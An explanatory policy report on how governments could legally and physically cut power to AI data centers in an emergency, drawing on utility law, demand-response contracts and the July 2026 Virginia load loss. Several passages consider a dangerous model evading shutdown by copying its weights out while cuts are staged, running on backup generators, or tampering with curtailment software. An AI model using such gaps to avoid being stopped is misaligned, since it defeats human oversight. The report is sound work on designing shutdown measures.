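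FERC has more direct authority over data centers on matters of reliability. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of registered company, the owners and the operators of computational loads. Registration would give officials a contact at each site, which PJM's registry may not do. But NERC's standards exist to protect the grid, so they could not require a site to shut down because of what it was computing.

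### What a state commission can do

A state utility commission has four tools that could help with an emergency stop. They all work through the utility, and none is designed for AI.

The first is the tariff, the approved list of prices and terms on which a utility serves its customers. A commission can create a special class for very large customers with its own terms, including interruptible service. The terms bind both the utility and the customer, so a utility that disconnects a customer as its tariff allows faces much less risk from a lawsuit.

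Commissions can also approve the order in which utilities cut off customers in a shortage. Hospitals and emergency services are usually cut off last. A commission could place AI training campuses among the first. PJM wanted to do something similar, but a state has a much stronger legal basis for doing it.

Disconnection rules cover individual customers. They typically require a utility to give notice before cutting someone off for not paying, but let it act immediately if the customer's equipment is dangerous, for example because of faulty wiring. A data center running a dangerous model may have safe wiring and equipment, so the utility would need some other authority.

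Emergency orders are the most promising tool for a case nobody has planned for. Indiana, Ohio and Wisconsin have nearly identical laws that let their commissions temporarily change a utility's rates and schedules to prevent harm to the public. The commission decides whether there is an emergency, so it can act without a power shortage. But legislators seem to have had prices in mind, and a court might not accept that disconnecting a customer counts as changing a schedule. Indiana's law also mentions service and practices, which makes it easier to use.

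Utilities, however, have a duty to serve. A utility has a local monopoly, and in return it must serve everyone in its area on reasonable terms. It can't refuse customers because it disapproves of their business. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang has noted that in some states the local utility must serve retail loads, according to Utility Dive. So a utility that cut off an AI campus at an official's request, without a binding order, could be breaking the law.

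In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a city-owned utility to give customers notice and a chance to dispute a bill before disconnecting them, if state law allows disconnection only for good cause. The court had decided in 1974 that the same constitutional rule did not bind a private utility acting on its own. That exception would do little to help a government that ordered the cut, because the Constitution applies to the government's own order.

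The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, with a hearing later. An AI emergency could fit this reasoning well if the law behind the order clearly covered it and officials had specific evidence of danger, since a general fear of AI would probably not be enough.

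### Disconnecting a campus in Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and most of them are in PJM's region. Suppose officials learn on a mild day that a model running at a campus in Loudoun County, outside Washington, is helping to attack hospitals. The campus's utility is Dominion Energy, and the state regulator is the State Corporation Commission.

Dominion could physically disconnect the campus, but Virginia law requires utilities to serve anyone along their lines who wants service. Dominion's lawyers would want an order from someone with the authority to override that duty. PJM could not easily provide one, because there is no power shortage.

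The commission is better equipped than most to act quickly. It has three members, chosen by the legislature, and many of the powers of a court, including temporary injunctions. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it ordered utilities to stop disconnecting customers, only days after the state's attorney general requested it. The commission can therefore change disconnection rules statewide quickly, although that order did not deprive customers of anything.

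An order to disconnect one company would be harder to justify. The commission must normally give a party notice and a hearing before ruling against it. Because the commission usually deals with rates and service, it would probably have to rely on its general authority over utilities. The commissioners would also have to trust a federal agency's evidence about the model, some of which might be secret.

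The governor may be a better choice in an emergency. Virginia's emergency law covers man-made disasters, including sabotage, and lets the governor regulate the use of services and resources. Orders under it have the force of law, and violating one can bring up to a year in jail. Like the Texas act, the law does not specifically mention switching off a data center, so the company would have grounds to challenge an order in court, but the power would probably be off by then.

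The commission could contribute more by preparing for an emergency. In November 2025 it created a rate class for Dominion customers that need at least 25 MW and use it steadily. The class takes effect in 2027, comes with 14-year contracts, and is meant to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. The commission could try to add a condition requiring these customers to accept immediate disconnection when a named official certifies an AI emergency, and to keep their generators off until the official allows a restart.

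A condition like that would address both the utility's duty to serve and its fear of lawsuits. Data center companies might argue that the commission regulates electricity and has no authority to make rules about AI. The part on generators would be the easiest to challenge because the customer owns them. Even a condition that covered only the grid supply would save hours of legal work, and the legislature could cover the rest.

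### Utilities outside the commissions

Some data centers in Loudoun and neighboring Prince William County get their power from the customer-owned Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative rather than Dominion. Virginia's commission regulates cooperatives, but commissions in many other states have little or no authority over them. The nearby city of Manassas runs and oversees its own electric utility. An order from the commission could therefore apply to one data center but not to another a few miles away.

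City-owned utilities are sometimes easier to use for an emergency stop, because the government giving the order also owns the breakers. In August 2020, the mayor of Los Angeles had the city's utility cut off power to a house in the Hollywood Hills that had hosted large parties during the pandemic. The city acted after warnings, and it did so because of the parties, not because electricity was short. An emergency stop would also disconnect customers because of what they were doing, but on a much larger scale.

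But a city may also depend on the data center for taxes and jobs, and a small city's utility may never have planned for such an order. Cooperatives have a similar problem, because their boards answer to their members and one data center can bring in a large part of a cooperative's revenue.

Federal authority over these utilities is also patchy. The Federal Power Act exempts public bodies and many cooperatives from its provisions unless a provision specifically includes them. For this reason, FERC's June order to PJM left out the public utility in Cleveland and the East Kentucky Power Cooperative, among others. Congress listed section 215A, on attacks on the grid, among the provisions that include them, but did not list section 202(c). A city-owned utility might therefore challenge a section 202(c) emergency order that it had not requested.

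The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that produces most of the electricity in Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. It sells this power mainly through 153 local utilities, whose rates it also regulates. State commissions have almost no authority over TVA, and it balances its own grid, so no regional operator is involved. The president appoints its board with the Senate's consent and can remove members. This probably gives the White House more influence over TVA than over any private utility, but influence over the board is not a legal power to make TVA cut off a customer.

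### Cutting power to five campuses at once

To stop a widely used model, officials might need to disconnect several campuses at the same time. The table shows the most plausible legal routes for disconnecting five large AI sites in different states when the grid is healthy everywhere. No court has tested any of these routes for this purpose.

| Campus | Utility | Regulator | Grid operator | Likely legal route |
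|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | Indiana Michigan Power, part of AEP | Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission | PJM | Commission's emergency order on service |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | Memphis Light, Gas and Water, supplied by TVA | City of Memphis and TVA | TVA | Instruction from the city or TVA |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | AEP Texas | Public Utility Commission of Texas | ERCOT | Governor's disaster order |
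| Microsoft Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | We Energies | Public Service Commission of Wisconsin | Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) | Governor's or commission's emergency order |
| Meta Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | AEP Ohio | Public Utilities Commission of Ohio | PJM | Governor's or commission's emergency order |

Cutting the grid supply would take five orders to utilities, each under a different law. The four grid operators would need a warning, because each would lose a large load. Shutting off the backup power would take another five orders, to the companies operating the campuses. That makes at least fourteen orders and warnings. Other companies might also need one, such as Lancium at Abilene or American Transmission Company, which owns the high-voltage lines in that part of Wisconsin.

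A small team could send the fourteen messages in a few minutes. It would take much longer to persuade five sets of state or local officials, each with their own lawyers, to sign an order on evidence they had just seen. If each had a 90% chance of getting its utility to act within an hour, and these chances were independent, there would be only a 59% chance that all five campuses would be off in time. The chances would not be independent, though, since a doubt that stopped one governor might stop the others.

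The cuts would also have to happen at the same time. If Texas acted first, the developer or the model could detect that Abilene had lost power and start copying files out of the other four sites. It would be better for all five utilities to prepare their switching orders and then open the breakers at an agreed time, even if they had to wait a few minutes for the slowest. The grid operators might prefer to spread the cuts out, but no single operator would lose as much load as PJM did in July.

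### Whether one federal order would be enough

This may overstate the difficulty, because AEP owns the utilities at three of the five campuses. One call to its headquarters might get all three to act, although its companies in Texas and the Midwest may work from separate control rooms. Officials would have to reach only three organizations, AEP, We Energies, and Memphis Light, Gas and Water, before dealing with the campuses themselves.

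This is a good reply about the physical work, but AEP's headquarters can't create a legal duty that doesn't exist. Its three utilities would still answer to three commissions and could face lawsuits in three states.

A single federal order would be more useful, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state rules. It could name all five utilities and all five campus operators and set one time for the cut. If an AI system were attacking the grid, section 215A might already allow such an order, including for Memphis and TVA. If the grid were healthy, section 202(c) almost certainly would not allow it, and it is unclear whether the Defense Production Act would.

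Congress can still fill this gap despite FERC's October decision, because FERC was applying the division of authority in the Federal Power Act, which Congress can change. A new law should apply directly to utilities and data centers, because the Constitution does not allow Congress to make state commissions carry out a federal program. A city-owned utility might raise the same objection, but the Supreme Court has generally let Congress apply a rule to publicly owned businesses when it also applies to private ones.

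Such a law could be modeled on a federal statute that has, since 1961, required telephone companies to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency tells them in writing that a customer is using it for illegal gambling across state lines. The company doesn't have to check whether this is true, and it is protected from claims for damages when it complies. The customer can challenge the decision in court. A version for electricity would need to drop the requirement to give the customer reasonable notice first, and it would need to cover a data center's generators as well as its grid connection.

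## Google's demand-response agreements and who decides when load is cut

A utility can cut a customer's power with much less legal risk if the customer has already agreed to it. Many large customers agree to demand response, a milder arrangement in which they are only asked to reduce their load. Data centers have rarely taken part. According to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*, a 2024 Department of Energy report found no data centers in the United States, other than Google's, that adjusted their operations to help the grid.

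Google first moved tasks that could wait, such as processing YouTube videos, away from hours when the grid was strained. In 2024 it also reduced machine-learning work during three grid events in Omaha, according to Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*. On August 4, 2025, it announced agreements to do the same for Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the American Public Power Association reported.

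### What Google has agreed to

By March 2026, Google had signed contracts with three more utilities, bringing its total demand response to 1,000 MW (Terrell, 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). Most of that capacity is promised from data centers that have not yet opened.

| Utility | Data center | Agreed reduction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I&M | Fort Wayne, Indiana | Secret | Site running since late 2024, contract approved April 2026 |
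| TVA | Not announced | Not announced | Agreement announced August 2025 |
| Entergy Arkansas | West Memphis, Arkansas, up to 600 MW | Not announced | Service from February 2027 |
| Minnesota Power | Hermantown, Minnesota | Not announced separately | Contract sent to regulators March 2026 |
| DTE Energy | Van Buren Township, Michigan, 1,000 MW | 350 MW | Service planned from December 2027 |

The Michigan figure comes from Latitude Media's *In Michigan, Google is funding 2 GW of clean power*. If the five contracts make up the whole total, the other four add up to about 650 MW. Entergy (2026) says only that its program reduces the data center's power use during peak hours, and Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026) reports that most of the contract is confidential. In Minnesota, demand response is part of a 15-year supply contract that Minnesota Power submitted to the state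 commission in its *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026).

The Indiana contract is the best documented publicly, in the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026). The contract contains two programs. Under the first, which suits Google's operations, I&M can call for reductions at its discretion, within limits on notice and hours. The second meets the requirements of PJM's emergency demand-response program. The public version leaves out the megawatts, the notice period and the maximum hours. Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for a consumer group and had access to the full contract, said the reduction was only a small percentage of the site's load.

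The commission doubted that these terms were trade secrets and opened a separate case to decide whether to publish them. I&M also agreed to report confidentially how often Google reduces its load and for how long. Until this information is public, outsiders can't check how well the best-known contract of this kind works.

Google's announcements refer to machine-learning work in general and do not distinguish between training new models and running finished ones. They are more specific about what Google wants to protect, including Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as healthcare. Google therefore chooses which work to delay, and it might keep a dangerous model running.

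Google has also started paying other electricity customers to use less power. In June 2026 it agreed to fund a 100 MW virtual power plant in PJM's region, which combines many small reductions and other resources so that they act like one power plant. *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (Lutz, 2026) reported that Google's head of data center energy said paying other customers to shift their use is often faster and cheaper than making data centers flexible. Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW* (2026) reported that the plan had grown to more than 1,000 MW by October. Reducing other customers' air conditioning also helps the grid, but it doesn't stop an AI model.

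### Who controls the cut

Demand-response programs differ in who can cut the load. The utility may open a switch, the grid operator may send a signal that the customer's equipment acts on, or the customer may make the decision, with a penalty for not cutting.

Idaho Power's program for farmers is a simple example of a utility cutting load itself. The company installs devices on irrigation pumps and uses them to turn the pumps off on summer afternoons and evenings, for up to 4 hours a day, 16 hours a week and 60 hours a season. The farmers receive bill credits and don't have to do anything when a shutoff starts.

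The closest equivalent for an AI campus is in Saline Township, Michigan, where an Oracle subsidiary is developing a 1,383 MW site for OpenAI. State regulators approved its power contracts in December 2025 on the condition that DTE prioritize load reductions during emergencies, according to T&D World's *Michigan Regulators Approve DTE Data Center Power Contracts with Added Ratepayer Protections* (2025). The campus would apparently lose power before other customers. The contract also has a minimum bill based on 80% of demand, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). DTE would therefore lose little revenue in a shutdown, unless the order also excused the customer from paying.

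A 430 MW AI data center near Center, North Dakota, must reduce its draw from the grid to an agreed level when MISO, the regional grid operator, declares an emergency or calls on the site's registered capacity. Montana-Dakota Utilities passes on MISO's instruction by phone, text, email or electronic signal. Montana-Dakota's *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) contains the utility's contract with a subsidiary of Applied Digital, which builds and runs data centers for AI companies.

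The utility's standard rate gives it a broader right to interrupt customers. It gave up most of that right in this agreement because AI data centers are more sensitive to interruptions, so it can no longer interrupt this data center to save money or relieve congestion. If the data center has arranged enough capacity to cover its demand, it doesn't have to make the agreed emergency reductions either, and it loses power only when firm customers do.

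The contract measures only the power the site draws from the grid. It states several times that the data center may keep running on its own generators, so a successful response could leave every server on. It also bars the utility, Montana-Dakota, from requiring the complete-shutdown tests that an emergency stop would need.

Google's contract in Indiana gives the customer the most control over load cuts. Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) asks for a reduction, and Google carries it out by limiting or moving computing. Google earns bill credits for the reductions it makes and must repay part of its annual credit if it falls short, according to New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning*. Mellinger called the penalty modest compared with what a failure could cost I&M, but the commission found it adequate.

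| | Idaho Power's irrigation program | Montana-Dakota's AI data center | I&M's contract with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the event | The utility | MISO | The utility |
| Who makes the reduction | The utility | The data center | Google |
| Limit on hours | 60 a season | None for grid emergencies | Secret |
| Consequence of not reducing | The utility's switch has already cut the power | Penalties and replacement costs | Repayment of part of the annual credit |
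| What has to fall | The pump's electricity | Power taken from the grid | Google's load at the site |

Only the utility's switch works if the customer refuses to cut its load, and even that would not be enough on a campus with generators. Designs that rely on the customer can be more precise, because the data center's staff and software can identify which job runs on which chip. That precision is useful only if the company is willing to cooperate and its software still works.

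### Slowing chips on request

Emerald AI, a startup in Washington, D.C., has tested how precisely software can control a data center's power use. Its program receives a power target and selects which computing jobs to slow down, pause or move. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes a test on May 3, 2025, using 256 NVIDIA chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. This account is not independent, because NVIDIA has invested in Emerald AI, but the local utility, Salt River Project, set the power target.

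The software took 15 minutes to reduce the cluster's power by 25% and held it there for three hours around the evening peak. When the event ended, the cluster returned to normal without exceeding its original level. Avoiding a rebound matters to a utility because a rush of delayed work could create a new peak.

The testers grouped the jobs by how much delay they could accept. Among the flexible jobs, the least flexible could lose up to 10% of their average speed over six hours, the middle group up to 25%, and the most flexible up to 50%. Users can label their own jobs, or Emerald's AI agents can predict the right label. Training and fine-tuning are usually easier to delay than answering users' questions, but the software can send those questions to another data center where the grid has more spare capacity.

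A later trial used newer chips and simulated grid events at a London site run by the cloud company Nebius. The partners, which included the British network company National Grid, reported cutting power use by up to 40%.

These results are useful to a grid operator, but a temporary reduction isn't an emergency stop. A training run slowed by 25% for three hours would finish 45 minutes late. Moving users' questions to another data center would keep a dangerous model available to everyone. Google's planned Michigan campus would still draw 650 MW after an unusually large reduction of 350 MW from full load.

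The Phoenix test was also very small. Its chips and servers would have drawn roughly a third of a megawatt, about 0.3% of the computing capacity of one building at Abilene. Large training runs are harder to slow evenly because thousands of chips must stay synchronized.

The same software that can pause one customer's training job to save power could also pause it at an official's request during an AI emergency, while leaving a hospital's work running. But a capable AI system might tamper with the software, and Emerald's version uses AI agents to make some of the decisions. Using the software would be a good first step, with the breakers ready to cut power if it failed.

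### What 100 MW of computing is worth

Whether a company will cut its load for money depends on how much its chips earn. An NVIDIA H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so 100 MW can run about 71,400 of them. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they bring in about $143,000 an hour, or $1,430 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is many times the price of the electricity.

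PJM's capacity price is a reasonable benchmark for what an interruptible customer might receive. The price is $329.17 per MW per day for the year starting June 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity*. At that price, 100 MW of reductions would earn about $12 million a year if PJM counted all of it. Google's actual credit in Indiana may be higher or lower, because I&M meets its capacity obligation outside PJM's auction.

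The payment is for being available, so its value per MWh depends on how often the utility asks for a reduction. The table assumes that the chips using the 100 MW stop completely during each event, and excludes the small saving on electricity.

| Hours of reductions per year | Payment per MWh | Lost rent per MWh | Net result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $6,010 | $1,430 | Gain of $9.2 million |
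| 50 | $2,400 | $1,430 | Gain of $4.9 million |
| 84 | $1,430 | $1,430 | About zero |
| 200 | $600 | $1,430 | Loss of $16.6 million |

At $4 per chip-hour, the company would break even at 42 hours, and at $1, at 168 hours. Slowing chips down should also cost less than stopping them, because a chip's speed usually falls by a smaller percentage than its power.

So an AI company can profit from rare, short interruptions but not from frequent ones. This helps explain why Google pays other customers to reduce their use, since many homes and businesses can delay an hour of cooling or charging for much less than $1,430 per MWh. Demand-response revenue in PJM rose 240% in a year, to $523.6 million in 2025, Utility Dive reported.

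To work, a penalty must also exceed the rent the company would keep by ignoring an event. Suppose the utility calls ten four-hour events a year. The company would keep about $570,000 in rent by ignoring one of them. If it then had to repay a tenth of its annual credit, or $1.2 million, it would do better to comply. A penalty below about 5% of the credit would be too small to deter it.

An emergency stop could last much longer than four hours. After 84 hours (three and a half days), the lost rent would exceed the whole year's credit. If losing that credit were the worst penalty, a company that cared only about money would give it up and keep the servers on. A developer racing to finish a new model might value its computing even more highly. Electricity market payments and penalties are therefore a poor way to enforce a shutdown, even though they work well for reducing demand on a hot afternoon.

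Data centers probably accept interruptions in order to connect to the grid sooner. Terrell describes demand response as a way for new data centers to do this. By the same estimate, starting up 100 MW one month earlier brings in about $104 million in rent, more than eight years of capacity payments. The net gain would be smaller, because some of the rent would go on operating costs and a company might be able to use the chips elsewhere in the meantime. Even so, a government that wanted data centers to accept an emergency stop would have much more leverage before they connect than afterwards.

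### Whether a government could use these contracts

None of the contracts described here gives a government agency the right to call for a reduction in load. Each contract is between a utility and its customer, which is not always the AI developer. In North Dakota the customer is a subsidiary of Applied Digital, and in Saline Township it is a subsidiary of Oracle. Google is unusual because it develops models and also runs its own data centers and chips.

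The events that trigger cuts are also grid problems, and a MISO emergency would almost never occur in North Dakota on a mild day with plenty of power. The contract preserves Montana-Dakota's right to shed the data center's load to deal with a "local emergency condition". An official might argue that a dangerous AI system at the site qualifies, but the clause uses the definition of load shedding in MISO's rules, so the phrase probably refers to a problem on the local network.

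The Indiana contract is more promising because I&M has some discretion over when to call for reductions. Officials could ask I&M to call for one during an AI emergency, without showing that power was short. Google might comply quickly, since it has the software ready. But it would only have to cut the agreed amount for the agreed hours, and it could argue that the contract was never meant for this purpose. Google could also make the cut by delaying harmless work and leaving the dangerous model running.

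A new law could change these contracts before they expire. The North Dakota contract is expressly subject to present and future laws on electric utilities, and any clause that conflicts with them changes automatically. In Indiana, the state commission can still revoke its approval of a customer's special contract. It could try to require an emergency clause as a condition of continued approval, although it would face the objection that AI safety is not part of its job.

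Commissions may have more influence before they approve a contract. DTE argued that the state commission could accept or reject Google's Michigan contracts but not change their terms, according to Planet Detroit. Even if DTE was right, a commission that can reject a contract can say what would persuade it to approve one. This chance may pass quickly, and the contracts often last 15 or 20 years. DTE wanted a decision by September 10, 2026, more than a year before it expected to start serving the campus, according to Argus Media's *Google, DTE deal hints at new power framework* (2026).

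The contracts are better evidence that some of the practical preparation is possible. The North Dakota data center must have at least two representatives whom the utility can reach at any hour and who have authority to coordinate a response. It must also maintain a switch, easily accessible to the utility, that can disconnect the site under load and lock in the open position. A recorder confirms when interruptions happen, and the utility's staff can enter the site without notice in an emergency.

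An emergency-stop clause like the one suggested for Virginia's large customers could use all of this. It should also let the utility test a complete shutdown, ideally before the data center opens, so that the test doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

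## The July 2026 loss of 3.8 gigawatts of data center load in Virginia

On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid in less than two minutes. This accident is the closest thing to a trial run of disconnecting many data centers at once. The lost load was more than three times the full load of the Abilene campus, and PJM, the region's grid operator, had never experienced a larger loss of this kind.

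### From a loose conductor to two waves of departures

The event began with a fault, a short circuit between two phases of a 230 kV Dominion Energy line. According to preliminary findings in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a joint presentation by PJM and Dominion, one of the line's conductors had pulled out of the sleeve holding it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat.

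Breakers at both ends disconnected the line within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. They then closed again automatically, in case the fault was temporary. It wasn't, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage nearby.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The breakers disconnect the line, reconnect it at once and disconnect it again |
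| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end tries again and fails |
| 7:56:33 | About 2,970 MW of load leaves the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes a last attempt, and the line stays off |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| About 8:06 | PJM's imbalance is back within its limit |
| By about 8:30 | The data centers have returned to the grid |

The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage in the area, so protective equipment moved other data centers to backup power too. The two waves may have been closer together than in Dominion's timeline, because PJM's readings show almost the whole drop by 7:56:45. Dominion's area lost 3,869 MW, or 22% of its load, while PJM's total load fell by slightly less, 3,779 MW.

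To bring the voltage down, automatic equipment and operators switched off six capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and switched on two reactors, which lower it. PJM also told power plants to produce less. Until they did, much of the surplus flowed to neighboring grids, and PJM's exports jumped by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. Frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz), peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM's imbalance was back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. Ting Labs, which runs a network of electrical sensors, detected the disturbance across the whole Eastern grid, with the sharpest effects lasting about two minutes.

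One data center also fed current back into the short circuit three times. The current could have come from the data center's own equipment or through its connection to another line. Either way, a dispatcher who has opened both ends of a line can't assume the line is dead.

### Whether the servers kept running

The data centers switched to on-site backup generation, according to the grid operator's account, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. News reports, including Utility Dive's, described them as having "tripped offline", which was true only of their grid connection.

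Most of the servers probably kept running. PJM and Dominion measured only the load on the grid, so their figures can't prove that every server stayed on, but data centers have batteries and generators to keep servers running without grid power. Dominion says that the two areas involved, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, process 70% of the world's internet traffic. Even if that figure is too high, people would have noticed if thousands of megawatts of servers had stopped there on a Wednesday morning.

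The July 22 event is therefore a good indication of what would happen if an emergency stop order went only to the utility. Dominion would open its breakers, PJM would lose several gigawatts of load, and the AI system would keep running on backup power. The main difference is that the data centers chose when to return to grid power in July, whereas in an emergency stop the utility would keep its breakers open and the generators would have to run for as long as the stop lasted.

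### The July 2024 event

PJM had a similar but smaller loss on July 10, 2024, when about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers, left the grid in Dominion's area, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. A lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, had failed on another 230 kV line, as Savalia explains in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). The breakers kept reconnecting the damaged line, and NERC counted six short circuits in 82 seconds. Dominion's timeline for July 2026 implies about six in 81 seconds.

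During a single voltage dip, a data center's UPS supplies the servers from its batteries and then returns them to grid power. But some systems also count the dips, and after several in quick succession, typically three within a minute, they move the whole load to the generators and leave it there. NERC (2025) called this a "3 strikes you're out" approach.

The timing in 2026 fits this explanation, since the first wave of load disconnected three seconds after the fourth short circuit. But PJM and Dominion have so far said only that the cause was probably the way data centers respond to abnormal voltage. The lost load equaled about 60% of the two counties' combined record data center demand, so many data centers probably stayed connected.

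A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW. The 2026 loss was two and a half times as large as either earlier loss, although the fault was just as ordinary.

### Why losing customers can endanger a grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a lot of load disappears, the plants keep producing at the old rate for a few seconds. The surplus energy makes their generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency.

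Voltage rises as well. A heavily loaded power line tends to pull voltage down, and operators compensate with capacitor banks and generator settings. When the load disconnects, the compensation remains and pushes the voltage too high. High voltage or frequency can damage equipment, and power plants may disconnect to protect themselves. If enough of them do, the surplus turns into a shortage and other customers lose power.

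According to NS Energy's summary of NERC's 2024 review, grid planners have long prepared for losing a large power plant, but not for losing this much load at once. Grid frequency stayed at a safe level during the event NERC reviewed.

How fast the frequency starts to rise depends on how much energy the spinning machines store:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load and E is the stored energy. The factor of 2 appears because the energy in a spinning machine grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% increase in speed increases the stored energy by about 2%.

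The Texas values in the table come from ERCOT (2026), which used them to study how large loads reconnect. The Eastern value is a rough estimate that assumes 400 GW of running generators, each storing enough energy to supply its full output for four seconds.

| Grid | Stored energy | Load lost | Initial rise in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern (estimate) | 1,600 GW-seconds | 3,800 MW | 0.07 Hz per second |
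| Texas, ERCOT's base case | 201 GW-seconds | 3,800 MW | 0.57 Hz per second |
| Texas, less spinning generation | 174 GW-seconds | 3,800 MW | 0.66 Hz per second |
| Texas, less spinning generation | 174 GW-seconds | 1,000 MW | 0.17 Hz per second |

So a loss the size of Virginia's would push frequency up eight or nine times as fast in Texas. These are starting rates for a load that disappears all at once. The rise soon slows because automatic controls reduce the power plants' output.

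On December 7, 2022, a series of faults near Odessa, Texas, removed about 1,600 MW of load, much of it from oil and gas sites. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz, two generators tripped, and the grid took 12.5 minutes to return to normal, according to Conto's *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (2025). Texas lost less than half as much load as Virginia did in 2026, but its frequency rose more than twice as far.

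### How much load Texas can lose at once

ERCOT puts the limit for a sudden loss of load at 3,200 MW, above which frequency might become unstable, according to Huang's *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (2026), a presentation on a proposed planning rule. An earlier ERCOT study used a threshold of 2,600 MW.

The limit depends on the grid's stored energy and on how far power plants can quickly reduce their output. For its original analysis, ERCOT chose the worst moment it found in its records, 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when the plants had very little room to reduce output, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025). On a busy afternoon the grid could probably lose more load.

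Texas may be approaching the limit. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) simulated faults at 147 places on the transmission network, with about 20 GW of large loads. In four groups of sites, a single fault could make 5,400 to 6,000 MW disconnect. The simulation assumed that every site was drawing its full approved power, but none of the groups yet draws more than 3,200 MW in total.

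Real faults provide less evidence. ERCOT (2025) examined 24 events at large electronic loads, all of them cryptocurrency mines. The largest loss of this kind it had observed by mid-2025 was 432 MW. AI campuses may have better batteries and different settings, so the simulations could be too pessimistic about them.

ERCOT warned in *M-A013126-02 Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) that if one of the four groups grows past the limit, it may restrict how much power the group's members can draw. Huang lists real-time curtailment as one option. This would give ERCOT a reason to curtail data centers even when electricity is plentiful, which most emergency powers do not. But ERCOT could curtail them only to protect the grid, and only enough to bring the group's load down to a safe level.

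### Cutting several gigawatts on purpose

A deliberate cut should be much safer than an accidental loss of the same size. PJM had no warning in July, but a government ordering an emergency stop could warn the grid operator, even if it kept the order secret from the campuses. The operator could then lower generation as the load fell, have capacitor banks switched off before the voltage rose, and choose the order of the cuts so that no area lost several campuses at once.

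If the campuses cooperated, they could reduce their load gradually, and the grid operator could reduce generation to match almost exactly. Otherwise, utilities would have to disconnect the campuses in steps.

The table sketches three ways officials could take 4,000 MW of AI load off the grid without the campuses' help, based on limits and events from Texas and PJM. A grid operator would have to check any such plan against conditions on the day.

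| | Texas, cautious | Texas, fast | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Four of 1,000 MW | 2,300 MW, then 1,700 MW | 1,500 MW, 1,500 MW, then 1,000 MW |
| Basis for the step size | ERCOT's limit on what one failure may disconnect at newer sites | ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit, with a margin | Losses that PJM absorbed in 2024 and 2025 |
| Wait between steps | 10–15 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time from first cut to last | 30–45 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 20 minutes |

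The waits are based on past recovery times of nine minutes in PJM in 2026 and 12.5 minutes in Texas in 2022. ERCOT sends power plants new instructions about every five minutes, so it can correct the balance two or three times during a wait of 10 to 15 minutes.

The fast Texas plan needs a margin because other data centers might disconnect on their own after the cut. In Virginia, the second wave of lost load was 37% as large as the first. With a second wave of that proportion, a cut of 2,300 MW would cause Texas to lose about 3,150 MW in total, just under its limit. A first cut of 3,000 MW could lead to a total loss of more than 4,000 MW.

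PJM might not need steps, since it got through a sudden, unexpected loss of 3,800 MW. But one good outcome does not prove that any loss of that size is safe. The outcome could be worse at night or when an important line is out for maintenance.

Spreading out the cuts also gives the remaining sites a warning. Under the cautious Texas plan, the last campus would have at least half an hour to send files elsewhere, which could be long enough to copy a very large model's weights. Officials could avoid most of this problem by having every site's data links cut at the same time, before the first power cut.

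Orders to shut off the campuses' generators wouldn't need to be issued in stages, because a site already running on its own power can stop without disturbing the grid.

Utilities would also need a plan for restoring power, because if 4,000 MW of load came back at once, frequency and voltage would fall instead of rising. They could reconnect the campuses in similar steps, with power plants raising their output each time.

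### New rules for staying connected

NERC, PJM and ERCOT all want data centers to have better ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. ERCOT's rule is the furthest along.

| | NERC | PJM | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | First standards filed with FERC, ride-through limits expected in 2027 | Filed with FERC on November 16, proposed start January 16, 2027 | Approved by the Texas commission in July |
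| Existing data centers | To be decided for ride-through | One year to comply | Mostly exempt |

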